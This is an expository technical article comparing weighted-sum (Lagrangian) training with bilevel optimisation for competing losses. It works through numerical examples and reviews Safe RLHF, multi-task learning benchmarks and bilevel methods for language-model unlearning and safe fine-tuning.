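# Bilevel optimisation as an alternative to weighted-sum (Lagrangian) training under competing objectives

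## What does a weighted sum of two losses do, and what does it miss?

Weighted-sum training and bilevel optimisation are two ways to train one model on two competing objectives. Weighted-sum training multiplies one loss by a fixed number, adds the other, and minimises the total. Bilevel optimisation minimises one loss only among the solutions that already minimise the other. Weighted sums are the default in machine learning, and people who propose a bilevel method usually present it as a way to fix the weighted sum's faults. The weighted sum does have faults, but fewer than its critics tend to list.

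Suppose a bank wants a neural network to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The network's adjustable numbers are called its parameters, written θ. A loss is a number that measures how badly the network does at a given θ, and F is the loss for wrong predictions. Training usually uses gradient descent, which computes the gradient ∇F (the direction in which F rises fastest), takes a small step in the opposite direction (θ ← θ − η∇F, where η is the step size), and repeats this thousands of times.

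The bank also wants the network to approve applicants from two groups at similar rates. It can measure this with a second loss G, such as the squared difference between the two approval rates. F and G conflict. If the bank trains on F alone, the network will use anything in the data that predicts repayment, including features that track group membership, and the approval rates may differ widely. Training on G alone lets the network reach zero loss by approving everybody, which makes its predictions useless. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, list fairness against accuracy as a standard case of this problem, along with helpfulness against harmlessness in language models. The usual remedy is to pick a weight λ and run gradient descent on F + λG. Researchers also call this scalarisation, because it turns two numbers into one (a scalar).

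### Comparing models on two losses

With two losses there is no single ranking of models. Suppose the bank has network A with F = 0.30 and G = 0.09, network B with F = 0.34 and G = 0.02, and network C with F = 0.36 and G = 0.04. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on both losses and strictly better on at least one. B dominates C, so the bank has no reason to choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on what the bank cares about.

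A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of loss pairs of all Pareto-optimal solutions. A solution is weakly Pareto optimal if no other solution is strictly better on both losses. Weakly Pareto-optimal solutions include some where one loss could still fall without the other rising.

These definitions compare a solution with every other possible solution, which no training run can do. Gradients give only local information, and the corresponding local condition is Pareto stationarity. A point is Pareto stationary if there are non-negative weights a and b, not both zero, for which a∇F + b∇G = 0. At any other point, some small step lowers both losses. When a and b are both positive and the gradients are not zero, the two gradients point in opposite directions.

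For smooth losses without constraints, every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto stationary. A Pareto-stationary point need not be Pareto optimal, just as a point where a function has zero slope need not be its minimum. In *Multi-objective Deep Learning*, Peitz and Hotegni (2024) call Pareto-stationary points "Pareto critical" and describe them as excellent candidates for Pareto optima.

### The guarantee, and its fine print

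Any global minimiser θ* of the weighted sum F + λG with λ > 0 is Pareto optimal. If some θ′ dominated θ*, then F(θ′) ≤ F(θ*) and G(θ′) ≤ G(θ*), with at least one inequality strict. Since λ is positive, multiplying the second inequality by λ keeps its direction, and adding the first gives F(θ′) + λG(θ′) < F(θ*) + λG(θ*). This contradicts the assumption that θ* is a minimiser.

The proof requires λ > 0 but not convexity or smoothness. When λ = 0, several solutions may tie on F but differ on G, and the minimiser may not be the one with the lowest G, so it is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto optimal.

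This result assumes that θ* is a global minimiser, but training a deep network might end in a local minimum, which is only guaranteed to be at least as good as nearby points. The same proof then shows that no nearby point dominates θ*, though a distant one may. In the extreme case, both losses are the same function of one parameter, (θ² − 1)² + 0.3θ + 1. It has one valley near θ = 0.96, where the loss is about 1.29, and a deeper one near θ = −1.04, where it is about 0.69. Descent from θ = 2 with small steps stops in the shallow valley, which is a local minimum of F + λG for every λ, and the deeper valley dominates it. If training stops at a point that merely has zero gradient, we know only that ∇F + λ∇G = 0, which makes the point Pareto stationary.

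*AHA* (2025), a paper on online highlight detection, defends its fixed weights by claiming that a weighted sum of well-behaved losses converges to a point on the Pareto front, where no objective can improve unless another gets worse. For a deep network, this argument requires training to find the global minimum of the weighted sum, and nobody can check that it has.

Whether some λ exists for every point on the front is a separate matter. Two quadratic losses in two parameters, x and y, show the good case:

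F = (x − 1)² + (y − 1)²

G = x² + (y + x/2)²

F is zero at (1, 1), where G is 3.25. G is zero at (0, 0), where F is 2. Setting the gradient of F + λG to zero gives two linear equations, 2(x − 1) + λ(2.5x + y) = 0 and 2(y − 1) + λ(x + 2y) = 0, and three choices of λ give:

| λ | x | y | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10/19 | 11/19 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 6/17 | 7/17 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 4/19 | 5/19 | 1.17 | 0.18 |

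Both losses here are convex (bowl-shaped). For convex losses, *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) states the partial converse of the guarantee: every point on the front is the answer to some choice of non-negative weights. So raising λ from near zero traces the whole front, from the end where F = 0 to the end where G = 0, and the weighted sum misses no point on it. The only drawback is that you can't tell which point a given λ leads to, such as G = 0.47 for λ = 1, without solving the problem first.

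### Where no weight works

Now suppose a model has a single parameter t between 0 and 1, with losses G = t and F = 1 − t². Raising t lowers F and raises G, so every value of t is Pareto optimal. The reachable pairs (G, F) = (t, 1 − t²) form a concave front, a curve that bulges away from the origin.

The weighted sum is 1 − t² + λt. Its second derivative in t is −2 for every λ, so it is concave and its minimum is at an endpoint, t = 0 or t = 1. The sum is 1 at t = 0 and λ at t = 1, so minimising it gives t = 1 when λ < 1, t = 0 when λ > 1, and a tie when λ = 1. The balanced solution t = 0.5, with G = 0.5 and F = 0.75, is Pareto optimal, but it doesn't minimise the weighted sum for any λ. It is also Pareto stationary, with λ = 1, and at that weight it maximises the sum.

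Minimising F subject to G ≤ 0.5 fixes this. It gives t = 0.5 directly, because F falls as t grows and the constraint keeps t from exceeding 0.5.

Gradient descent makes the failure look like a tuning problem. The weighted sum peaks at t = λ/2, so a run that starts to the left of the peak ends at 0 and one that starts to the right ends at 1. With λ = 0.4, a run that starts at t = 0.1 ends at 0 and a run that starts at t = 0.3 ends at 1. Changing λ only moves the dividing line. In *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021), Degrave and Korshunova show the same behaviour in simulation, where solutions form two clusters, each ignoring one of the losses, whatever the weight. They add that real fronts are usually a mix of convex and concave stretches, and that nobody can plot the front of a large network to find out. A loss that is convex in the network's output does not guarantee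 a convex front, because the front depends on the loss's shape as a function of the parameters.

The constrained version, which Peitz and Hotegni call the ε-constraint method, handles both shapes. If the global minimiser of F subject to G ≤ ε is unique, it is Pareto optimal, because any solution that dominated it would also satisfy the constraint and have an F at least as low, making it a second minimiser. ε can also be chosen directly, because it is a limit on G itself. A bank that wants approval rates within ten percentage points of each other can let G be the squared gap and require G ≤ 0.01, whereas with a weighted sum it would have to train the network several times to find a suitable λ. However, the constrained problem is harder to optimise.

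### Three things that go by the name "Lagrangian"

The textbook way to handle a constraint is to form the Lagrangian, F + λ(G − ε), in which λ becomes a multiplier that sets how heavily violations are penalised. For a fixed λ, the term −λε is constant, so minimising the Lagrangian is the same as minimising the weighted sum F + λG. This is why many machine-learning papers call weighted-sum training "the Lagrangian approach", although at least three procedures that behave differently share that name.

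The simplest keeps λ fixed for the whole run:

θ ← θ − η(∇F + λ∇G)

The weighted sum does not include the threshold ε. Some papers first solve the dual problem to find the best λ for a given ε, then train with that λ. This is still a weighted sum, though it looks more principled. In the concave example with ε = 0.5, the dual problem is to find the λ that maximises the minimum over t of 1 − t² + λ(t − 0.5). That minimum is the smaller of 1 − λ/2 (at t = 0) and λ/2 (at t = 1), so the best λ is 1, which gives a value of 0.5. The true optimum is 0.75. Training with λ = 1 ends at t = 0 or t = 1, and t = 1 violates the constraint. Degrave and Korshunova's second post, on constrained alternatives, shows runs that do this.

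The Lagrangian method proper updates the multiplier during training:

θ ← θ − η(∇F + λ∇G)

λ ← max(0, λ + α(G − ε))

Here α is a second step size. λ rises while G is above the threshold and falls while G is below it, stopping at zero. This method is called descent–ascent because θ moves down the Lagrangian and λ moves up it. With the two quadratic losses and ε = 8/17, it converges to λ = 1 and the point in the table's middle row if the steps are small enough.

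On a concave front, training that adjusts λ as it goes can fail to settle. The solution of the t example is t = 0.5 with λ = 1. If t moves to 0.51, the slope of the weighted sum is −2(0.51) + 1 = −0.02, so descent pushes t further up, away from the solution. Meanwhile λ climbs until it is large enough to pull t back. By then λ is too large, and t overshoots to the other side.

Let u = t − 0.5 and v = λ − 1. For small steps the updates follow u′ = 2u − v and v′ = ru, where r is the ratio of λ's step size to t's. Solutions grow or shrink like e^(μs), where s is training time and μ² − 2μ + r = 0. The two roots have a positive sum and a positive product, so both have positive real parts. The error therefore grows for every r, and tuning the step sizes can't help. Degrave and Korshunova see endless oscillation in their own concave example, and remark that a researcher can still get a nice-looking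 result by stopping at the right moment.

Their remedy, which they trace to a 1988 conference paper by John Platt and Alan Barr, is to add damping:

θ ← θ − η(∇F + [λ + c(G − ε)]∇G)

The multiplier follows the same rule as before. The extra term is the gradient of a quadratic penalty, (c/2)(G − ε)², so the procedure is an augmented Lagrangian. In the t example, the equation for μ becomes μ² + (c − 2)μ + r = 0. The error shrinks once c exceeds 2, because the penalty then adds enough upward curvature to turn the maximum into a minimum.

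Degrave and Korshunova write that the damping changes only how fast training finds the solution. This is true when c is above the cut-off. Their code uses c = 10, but the t example would still diverge with c = 1, and nobody knows the cut-off for a real network. Their code also clips λ at zero but not the whole bracket, so when G is well below ε, the bracket goes negative and training needlessly pushes G back up towards ε. The textbook form for an inequality clips the whole bracket.

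### An updated multiplier at work: Safe RLHF

The best-known use of an updated multiplier in language models is Safe RLHF. Ordinary RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people compare pairs of responses, trains a reward model to predict their preferences, and then trains the language model to score well on it. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the harm labels, with zero marking the border between harmless and harmful. In the notation used here, F is minus the average reward, G is the average cost, and the problem is to minimise F subject to G ≤ ε. They first required every response to meet the limit, but reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they limited the average instead. They set ε to 0 in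 the first of three training rounds and to −3 in the other two.

Their multiplier rule updates the logarithm of λ, ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(G − ε), with α set to 0.01 and later 0.04, and G estimated by a moving average. The logarithm keeps λ positive. Degrave and Korshunova call this kind of parametrisation a bad idea, because λ should reach exactly zero when the constraint holds with slack. The step in ln λ is also proportional to λ, so a multiplier that has shrunk close to zero recovers slowly when the model starts to violate the constraint again. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same rule to models that take images as well as text.

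After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. That drop reflects the whole pipeline, including fresh human labels in each round and deliberate attacks on the model from the second round on. The relevant test of the multiplier is the comparison with fixed weights. Dai and colleagues trained with seven of them (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The extreme weights favoured one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of Safe RLHF.

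If the fixed weights lost, the reason is more likely to be gaps in a grid with only two values between 0.5 and 5, or the path that training took, than a concave front. Average reward and average cost are both linear in the probabilities that a model assigns to its responses. Over all possible response distributions, the front is therefore convex, and some fixed weight has the same optimum as the constrained problem. The updated multiplier does clearly offer a way to reach a stated threshold without a sweep.

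Later results are mixed too. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) compared Safe RLHF with Reward Soup, which trains one model per goal and averages their parameters. They scored both methods with Dai and colleagues' own reward and cost models. On Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF did better on both helpfulness (0.94 against 0.46) and harmlessness (5.04 against 4.76). On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Reward Soup did better on both measures. With GPT-4o as the judge, the result on Llama-3.2-3B also reversed.

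Safe RLHF's guarantees are weaker than its scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu et al., 2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal assurance that the finished model meets its constraint, and replaces the average with a limit that must hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists other successors, including one that constrains the whole distribution of costs and one that needs only supervised learning. Its own method leaves the model's weights frozen and makes the trade-off while the model generates text. Two other lines of work address the multiplier directly.

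*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) keeps λ fixed instead of updating it. It minimises F + λ·max(0, G − ε), so the penalty applies only to the excess of G over the threshold ε. Because of the kink at ε, any λ above 1.5 now returns t = 0.5 exactly in the t example.

Pandit and colleagues prove that the excess is at most δ if λ is at least R/δ, where R bounds the size of the reward. The penalised optimum can't score worse than the best solution that obeys the constraint, so λ times the excess is at most the difference in F between the two. Under the stated assumption, rewards can run from −R to R and that difference can be as large as 2R, so λ should be at least 2R/δ. The constant R/δ is right for rewards between 0 and R. The theorem also concerns the exact optimum, and in practice they train with a moderate λ that they do not derive from R. Human evaluators preferred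 their model in about 60% of comparisons, but it also has a new cost model, so it is hard to credit the penalty alone.

The other approach keeps the updates and tries to make them converge. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) note in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that standard theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the models along the training run, while developers deploy the last one. The last model can fail to converge even without a concave front. Suppose one player changes x to lower the product σxy while the other changes y to raise it, both updating at once with step size α. Each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²), which is always above 1, so they spiral outward.

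Their fix is an optimistic update, which replaces the multiplier's current gradient g with 2g minus the previous gradient to anticipate the next one. They prove that the last model then converges at a geometric rate if training can reach any response distribution, and that with a real network it converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The proof assumes, among other things, that some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin. In their experiment, which reuses the Safe RLHF starting model and its reward and cost models, the optimistic version met the constraint where the plain one had drifted. But they deliberately chose step sizes that made the plain method unstable. They used 0.5 for the multiplier, where Dai and colleagues used at most 0.04, and about five times the learning rate for the model. The experiment therefore shows that the optimistic version tolerates bad settings better,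 but is weaker evidence on whether Safe RLHF has a problem at its original settings.

### How strong the plain weighted sum is in practice

The concave example shows what a weighted sum can't do, but how often this matters in deep learning is an empirical question. The best evidence comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, each with its own loss. From about 2018, researchers proposed many multi-task optimisers, which adjust the task weights or the gradients at every step. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that the plain sum of the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat these more complicated optimisers in both supervised and reinforcement learning.

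Xin and colleagues plotted the fronts. They trained models to translate from English into two languages at once and varied the weight by changing the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. Every multi-task optimiser they tried landed on the curve from this sweep. If the front had been concave, the sweep would have produced two clusters at the ends instead of a curve. For French and Romanian, with only about 600,000 Romanian training examples, weights near 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages together, and no optimiser found them.

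The optimisers were also slow, because they need a separate gradient for each task, which cut training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Spending the extra time on a deeper network instead moved the whole front towards lower loss. Xin and colleagues traced many of the gains in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. A slight shift in a coarse grid of learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did.

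*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) examines whether weighted sums can explore the full Pareto front, even for linear networks. Later papers cite it for the finding that they cannot reach the non-convex parts. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) mentions this limit and tests how much it matters in practice by comparing fixed weights with ten multi-task optimisers on three computer-vision benchmarks. The scores below are the average loss of performance, in per cent, relative to a separate network for each task, so negative numbers mean that sharing a network helped.

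| | NuScenes | CityScapes | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights equal | 1.14 | 10.62 | 0.97 |
| Best of 20 fixed weightings | −0.44 | −1.42 | −6.73 |
| Best multi-task optimiser | 0.63 | −0.92 | −6.35 |
| AutoScale (condition-number version) | −0.37 | −0.03 | −5.67 |

The tuned weighted sum comes first on all three benchmarks. Equal weights do badly on CityScapes, so tuning matters a great deal, and Kurin and colleagues' plain sum isn't a safe default everywhere. However, the score for fixed weights is the best of 20 runs, which inflates it by an unknown amount. On NYUv2, the optimiser FairGrad also let individual tasks get worse by a total of only 1.04%, against 3.29% for the tuned weights. That total is the relevant measure when no task can be sacrificed.

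Twenty runs also take a long time. One run on NuScenes, a driving dataset, takes 156 hours, so the search takes over 3,000. AutoScale tries to avoid this by spending the first fifth of a single run looking for weights that keep the task gradients well balanced, then fixing them for the rest. Much current work also aims to find weights with less compute, and *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) notes that recent methods which set weights from the losses commonly pose the choice as a bilevel problem.

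Recent applications give mixed evidence on whether weighting the losses is enough. *Forest-Chat* (2026), a system that detects and describes changes in forests, needed no special treatment of conflicting gradients on most metrics, although the quality of its written descriptions depended on how the losses were balanced. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) argues that methods that only rescale losses cannot help when two task gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. Rescaling can't change the angle between two gradients, but at a Pareto-optimal point with a genuine trade-off the angle is 180 degrees, so a wide angle by itself doesn't show that training has gone wrong. The supporting experiment also ran seven rival optimisers at their default settings, and Xin and colleagues blamed under-tuned rivals for many of the earlier gains.

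## How does a bilevel problem rank two losses?

A weighted sum needs a weight, and a constrained problem needs a threshold. A bilevel problem needs neither, because it puts the two losses in order. Some of the variables, y, must take whatever values minimise G. The others, x, are then free to make F as low as possible, given how y will respond:

minimise F(x, y) over x and y, subject to y ∈ S(x) = argmin over y′ of G(x, y′)

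F is the upper-level loss and G is the lower-level loss. The argmin of a function is the set of points where it is lowest, so S(x) contains every y that minimises G for a fixed x.

The bilevel structure comes from situations where two parties control different things. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) gives the example of farmers who overuse fertiliser to raise their yields, polluting land and water. A government wants less pollution, but it can't decide how much fertiliser each farmer spreads. It can only offer a payment to farmers who stay within a certain range. So the government sets the payment x, taking into account that the farmers will then choose the amount y that earns them the most. The party that moves first is the leader, and the party that reacts is the follower. The leader's best choice, given that the follower will respond optimally, is a Stackelberg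 solution.

In his 1934 habilitation thesis, the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described markets in which one firm acts first and another responds after seeing the move. *Bilevel Learning*, by Grazzi, Pontil and colleagues, traces the later history. The idea interested mainly economists until 1973, when Bracken and McGill brought it into mathematical optimisation, with military applications. Candler and Norton then connected the two literatures and probably coined the name. Machine learning researchers arrived at the same structure separately. Bengio, and later Chapelle and colleagues, used gradients to tune hyperparameters, settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the strength of a penalty, but did not mention bilevel optimisation in their papers. Kristin Bennett and her co-authors made the connection explicit in a series of papers between 2006 and 2010.

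In hyperparameter tuning, F and G both measure prediction error, but on different sets of data. Researchers who apply the bilevel structure to competing losses split a model's parameters between the two levels, use the same parameters at both, or let the upper level choose weights or data for the lower one.

### What the constraint rules out

The two quadratic losses from the weighted-sum table become a bilevel problem once the leader sets x and the follower sets y:

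F = (x − 1)² + (y − 1)²

G = x² + (y + x/2)²

For a given x, the follower can't change the term x². The other term is a square, which is zero only at y = −x/2. So S(x) contains the single point y = −x/2, and the lowest value of G for that x is x². This lowest value, as a function of x, is the value function.

The leader can now choose only among points on the line y = −x/2. Pujara and Sinha call the set of allowed points the inducible region. The point (1, 1) has F = 0, but it is off the line, because if the leader sets x = 1, the follower chooses y = −0.5. No point off the line is allowed, however low its F is or however close it is to the line. The lower-level loss therefore acts as a constraint that allows only points where the follower has finished optimising.

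On the line, F = (x − 1)² + (x/2 + 1)² = 1.25x² − x + 2. The slope, 2.5x − 1, is zero at x = 0.4, which gives y = −0.2. At this point, F = 0.36 + 1.44 = 1.80 and G = 0.16 + 0 = 0.16. The point is the bilevel solution, although it is not Pareto optimal.

The outcome depends on the order of moves. If the leader treated y as fixed, its best choice would be x = 1 whatever y was, and the follower would answer with y = −0.5. This is the Nash point, where each choice is best with the other held fixed, and it has F = 2.25 and G = 1. The Stackelberg leader stops at x = 0.4 because each increase of 0.1 in x lowers y by 0.05, moving it further from 1, the best value for F. When best responses are unique, the leader can never do worse than at a Nash point, since it could choose the Nash value of x.

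Substituting the response doesn't always leave an easy problem. Grazzi and colleagues give the example F = y with G = (y − (x³ − x))². G is a parabola in y, but the leader must minimise x³ − x, which has a local minimum near x = 0.58 and decreases without bound as x goes to minus infinity.

*When Semivectorial Bilevel Optimization Reduces to Ordinary Bilevel Optimization* (Bonnel, 2020) distinguishes this kind of hierarchy from a two-criteria problem, whose solution is some sort of best compromise. In the running example, G ends at 0.16 only because F is lowest at that point on the line, without any weighing of 0.16 against 1.80.

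### Splitting one network between the losses

*Fair Bilevel Neural Network (FairBiNN)* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2024) divides the layers of a classifier into two sets. The accuracy layers are the leader and minimise the prediction loss F. The fairness layers are the follower and minimise G, the gap between the network's average outputs for two groups of people. All the layers feed into the same output, so each set affects both losses.

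They argue that a weighted sum may overlook the dependence between the two losses, while a bilevel problem models it. The bilevel problem models how the fairness layers readjust when the accuracy layers change, which is the −1/2 in y = −x/2 in the running example. A weighted sum also takes the dependence into account, since the gradients of F and λG cancel in every parameter at its minimum, but it has no order in which the accuracy layers are set first and the fairness layers then adjust to them.

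The order of moves between a government and its farmers is already given. In a neural network, one developer controls every layer, so the split is a design choice, and it limits the solutions that training can reach. The fairness layers are trained only on G. The accuracy layers are trained on F, and G affects them only through the effect of the fairness layers' response on F.

How the variables are split between leader and follower can also change the trade-off, even if each loss stays at the same level. Suppose the leader sets y in the running example and the follower sets x. The follower's response is now x = −0.4y, and the solution is roughly x = −0.21, y = 0.52, with F = 1.69 and G = 0.21. In a real network, the corresponding choice is which layers, and how many, are assigned to fairness.

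The bilevel formulation has no parameter that sets the trade-off between the two losses. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues vary the learning rate of the fairness layers to get different balances of accuracy and fairness. That learning rate is not part of the bilevel problem they state, so the different balances come from the training procedure.

### The same parameters at both levels

When both losses depend on all the parameters, the problem is to minimise F(θ) over the set of θ that minimise G. This is called a simple bilevel problem. It is also called lexicographic optimisation, because words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letters only if their first letters are the same.

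The main use of bilevel optimisation with language models is unlearning, or making a trained model lose particular knowledge, such as private data or copyrighted text, without retraining it from scratch. The forget loss is low when the model no longer reproduces the unwanted material, and the retain loss is low when it still does everything else well. *BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses the forget loss as G and the retain loss as F. *OFMU* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) uses the same order and adds a term to G that discourages the gradients of the two losses from aligning, so that forgetting does less damage to the model's other abilities.

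This form expresses only the priority of G over F, so even a large decrease in F can't justify any increase in G. In the running example, G has a single minimiser, (0, 0), so that point is the solution whatever loss we use for F. With the example's own F, the solution has G = 0 and F = 2.

F affects the result only when several solutions tie on G. Such ties are plausible in large networks. Grazzi and colleagues note that a linear model with more parameters than training examples has infinitely many solutions with zero training error, and that deep networks have many more sources of ties. In the bank example, a network that approves everyone has no gap in approval rates, but many networks that predict repayment usefully also have none. F can be used to choose among them.

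Reisizadeh and colleagues illustrate how bilevel optimisation differs from a weighted sum using one parameter θ and the losses F = (θ − 2)² and G = |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|. G equals 2 everywhere between −1 and 1 and is higher outside, so the bilevel solution is the point in that interval with the lowest F, which is θ = 1. Minimising the weighted sum F + λG gives the same solution for every λ of 1 or more, because G is constant on the interval and the point with the lowest F is best. The paper is therefore mistaken in saying that minimising F + λG as λ goes to infinity could give any value in the interval.

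A finite λ can keep the solution at θ = 1 because G has a kink there. When G is smooth, its gradient is zero at its minimum and can't offset the gradient of F, so with a finite λ the solution moves away from that minimum. In the running example, G is still 0.18 at λ = 2.

### An upper level that chooses weights or data

In the remaining form, the leader's variables lie outside the model. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) uses the lower level to train a model on a weighted sum of the losses of several groups of people, and the upper level to pick the weights that do best on a chosen fairness metric. The weights that a developer would otherwise tune by hand become the leader's variables, x.

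*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) chooses data in a similar way. Fine-tuning a language model on new examples can damage its safety training, so *SEAL* gives each example its own weight. The lower level fits the model to the weighted examples, and the upper level looks for weights that give the fitted model a low loss on a separate set of safe responses. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to medical advice, using safe responses that clinicians have reviewed.

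The upper level can lower F only by changing the training mix, which changes the trained model. It can't set the model's parameters directly, so it can reach only models that some weighting of the examples produces. If every mix of the available examples yields an unsafe model, the upper level can't produce a safe one.

### Which loss belongs on which level

In a simple bilevel problem the lower-level loss G has priority, despite its name, because the upper-level loss F can only choose among the solutions that minimise G. Reisizadeh and colleagues put forgetting at the lower level because privacy law and similar duties can make incomplete removal unacceptable. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri argue that if harmful content survives, the model's other abilities are irrelevant from a safety or compliance standpoint. If the duty to remove content is absolute, forgetting belongs at the lower level. Reisizadeh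 and colleagues also say that the reverse order worked badly in their tests, but they give no results for it.

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reverses the levels because of how nested methods train. These methods usually take several lower-level steps for each upper-level step. Forgetting is destructive, so putting it on the lower level would damage the model several times in a row before any step repairs it. *BLADE* therefore uses the lower-level steps to restore performance on the retained data, then takes one small forgetting step at the upper level.

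On a test of forgetting the Harry Potter books, their composite score was 0.818, against 0.742 for a version of BLUR. However, they also changed the forget loss, trained only a small add-on to the model, and updated a multiplier during training, so the higher score can't be attributed to the order of the levels alone. Taken literally, their formulation allows forgetting only where it doesn't raise the loss on the retained data. In practice they take a few lower-level steps and never reach the minimum, so their two levels describe a training schedule more than a ranking of goals.

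Shen et al. and Shi et al. put safety, the loss they most want to protect, on the upper level. That is reasonable in their setting because the leader can change what the follower minimises. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a related argument to a split network, making the part that estimates action values the leader and the part that processes observations the follower, because good value estimates are the ultimate goal.

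With split parameters, neither level automatically has priority. Suppose the owner of G leads in the running example and still sets x, while the owner of F follows and sets y. The follower always chooses y = 1, so the leader's best choice is x = −0.4. F rises from 1.80 to 1.96 and G from 0.16 to 0.80, so swapping the levels makes both losses worse.

### At its minimum, or below a threshold

Requiring G to be at its minimum is the strictest version of the constraint G ≤ ε, where ε is the lowest value G can take. In the running example, letting G rise from 0 to 0.18 lowers F from 2 to 1.17, as the weighted-sum table shows.

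Letting G rise slightly above its minimum can lower F by many times as much, because a smooth G is flat near its minimum. A small step of length d away from the minimum raises G by an amount proportional to d², but can lower F by an amount proportional to d. So minimising G exactly is a poor choice unless even a tiny increase in G is unacceptable.

In unlearning, the forget loss may have no minimum. The simplest forget loss is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the unwanted text. It falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training can keep lowering it, damaging the model as it goes. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, criticise BLUR and OFMU for not defining when forgetting is sufficient. They minimise the retain loss while requiring the model's prediction loss on the unwanted text to be at least a chosen threshold. Once the prediction loss reaches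 that threshold, the multiplier on the constraint can fall to zero, which stops the forgetting updates.

Other methods put the threshold on the retain loss. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) enforces the threshold with a multiplier updated during training, and Choi and colleagues object that the forgetting objective then stays active throughout training. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also limit the retain loss, setting the limit at a fraction of the model's average retain loss over one round of lower-level steps.

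Strict priority avoids having to choose a threshold ε, but a threshold can be rewritten as strict priority by replacing G with max(0, G − ε). Every solution with G ≤ ε then ties at the minimum of zero, and minimising F selects among them. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues build a similar flat region into their forget loss, which is exactly zero for a word once the model is uncertain enough about it.

### When the follower has several best responses

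If several values of y are optimal for the follower, the leader's choice of x no longer determines F. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) gives an example with F = x² + y², where the follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. When x is positive the follower picks y = 1, and when x is negative it picks y = 0. At x = 0, every y is equally good, so F could be anything from 0 to 1.

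The optimistic reading assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the solution is x = 0 and y = 0, with F = 0. The pessimistic reading assumes that ties go against the leader, so x = 0 gives y = 1 and F = 1. If x may be negative, the leader then does better with x = −0.1, which gives F = 0.01, and better still with x = −0.01, which gives F = 0.0001. F keeps falling as x approaches 0 from below but jumps to 1 at x = 0, so there is no best choice. Pujara and Sinha note that a pessimistic solution is guaranteed to exist only under stronger conditions, which exclude such jumps.

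The pessimistic reading is also harder to solve. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) explains that it has three levels, with a search for the worst of the follower's tied solutions between the leader's problem and the follower's. Grazzi and colleagues also describe a compromise that averages the best and worst cases with a fixed weight. They use the pessimistic reading for data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts training examples and must assume that the learner will reach the least damaged solution.

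When one developer trains one network on two losses, there is no opponent, so the optimistic reading is the natural one. A simple bilevel problem is already optimistic, because it minimises F over all the ties. In the running example, the follower's best response is unique, so the two readings agree.

Actual training may match neither reading. Grazzi and colleagues point out that the optimiser and its starting point determine which of the tied solutions training reaches. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, stochastic gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm, whatever F is. A bank that trains its fairness layers until the approval rates match could therefore end up with a network that approves everybody, even if another network with equal rates predicts repayment well.

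## Is the solution of a bilevel problem Pareto optimal?

When a bilevel problem's variables are split between a leader and a follower, its solution is usually not Pareto optimal. In the running example, the bilevel solution is x = 0.4 and y = −0.2, where F = 1.80 and G = 0.16. Minimising the weighted sum with λ = 3 means solving 9.5x + 3y = 2 and 3x + 8y = 2, which gives x = 10/67 and y = 13/67. At that point F is about 1.37 and G about 0.09, both lower than at the bilevel solution.

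The weight doesn't need careful tuning. Any λ between about 2.2 and 11.5 gives a point that dominates the bilevel solution:

| Point | x | y | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilevel solution | 0.40 | −0.20 | 1.80 | 0.160 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 2.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 0.160 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 3 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 1.37 | 0.094 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 11.5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.80 | 0.008 |

The weighted sum can match the bilevel solution's G with an F a third lower, or match its F with a G about nineteen times smaller.

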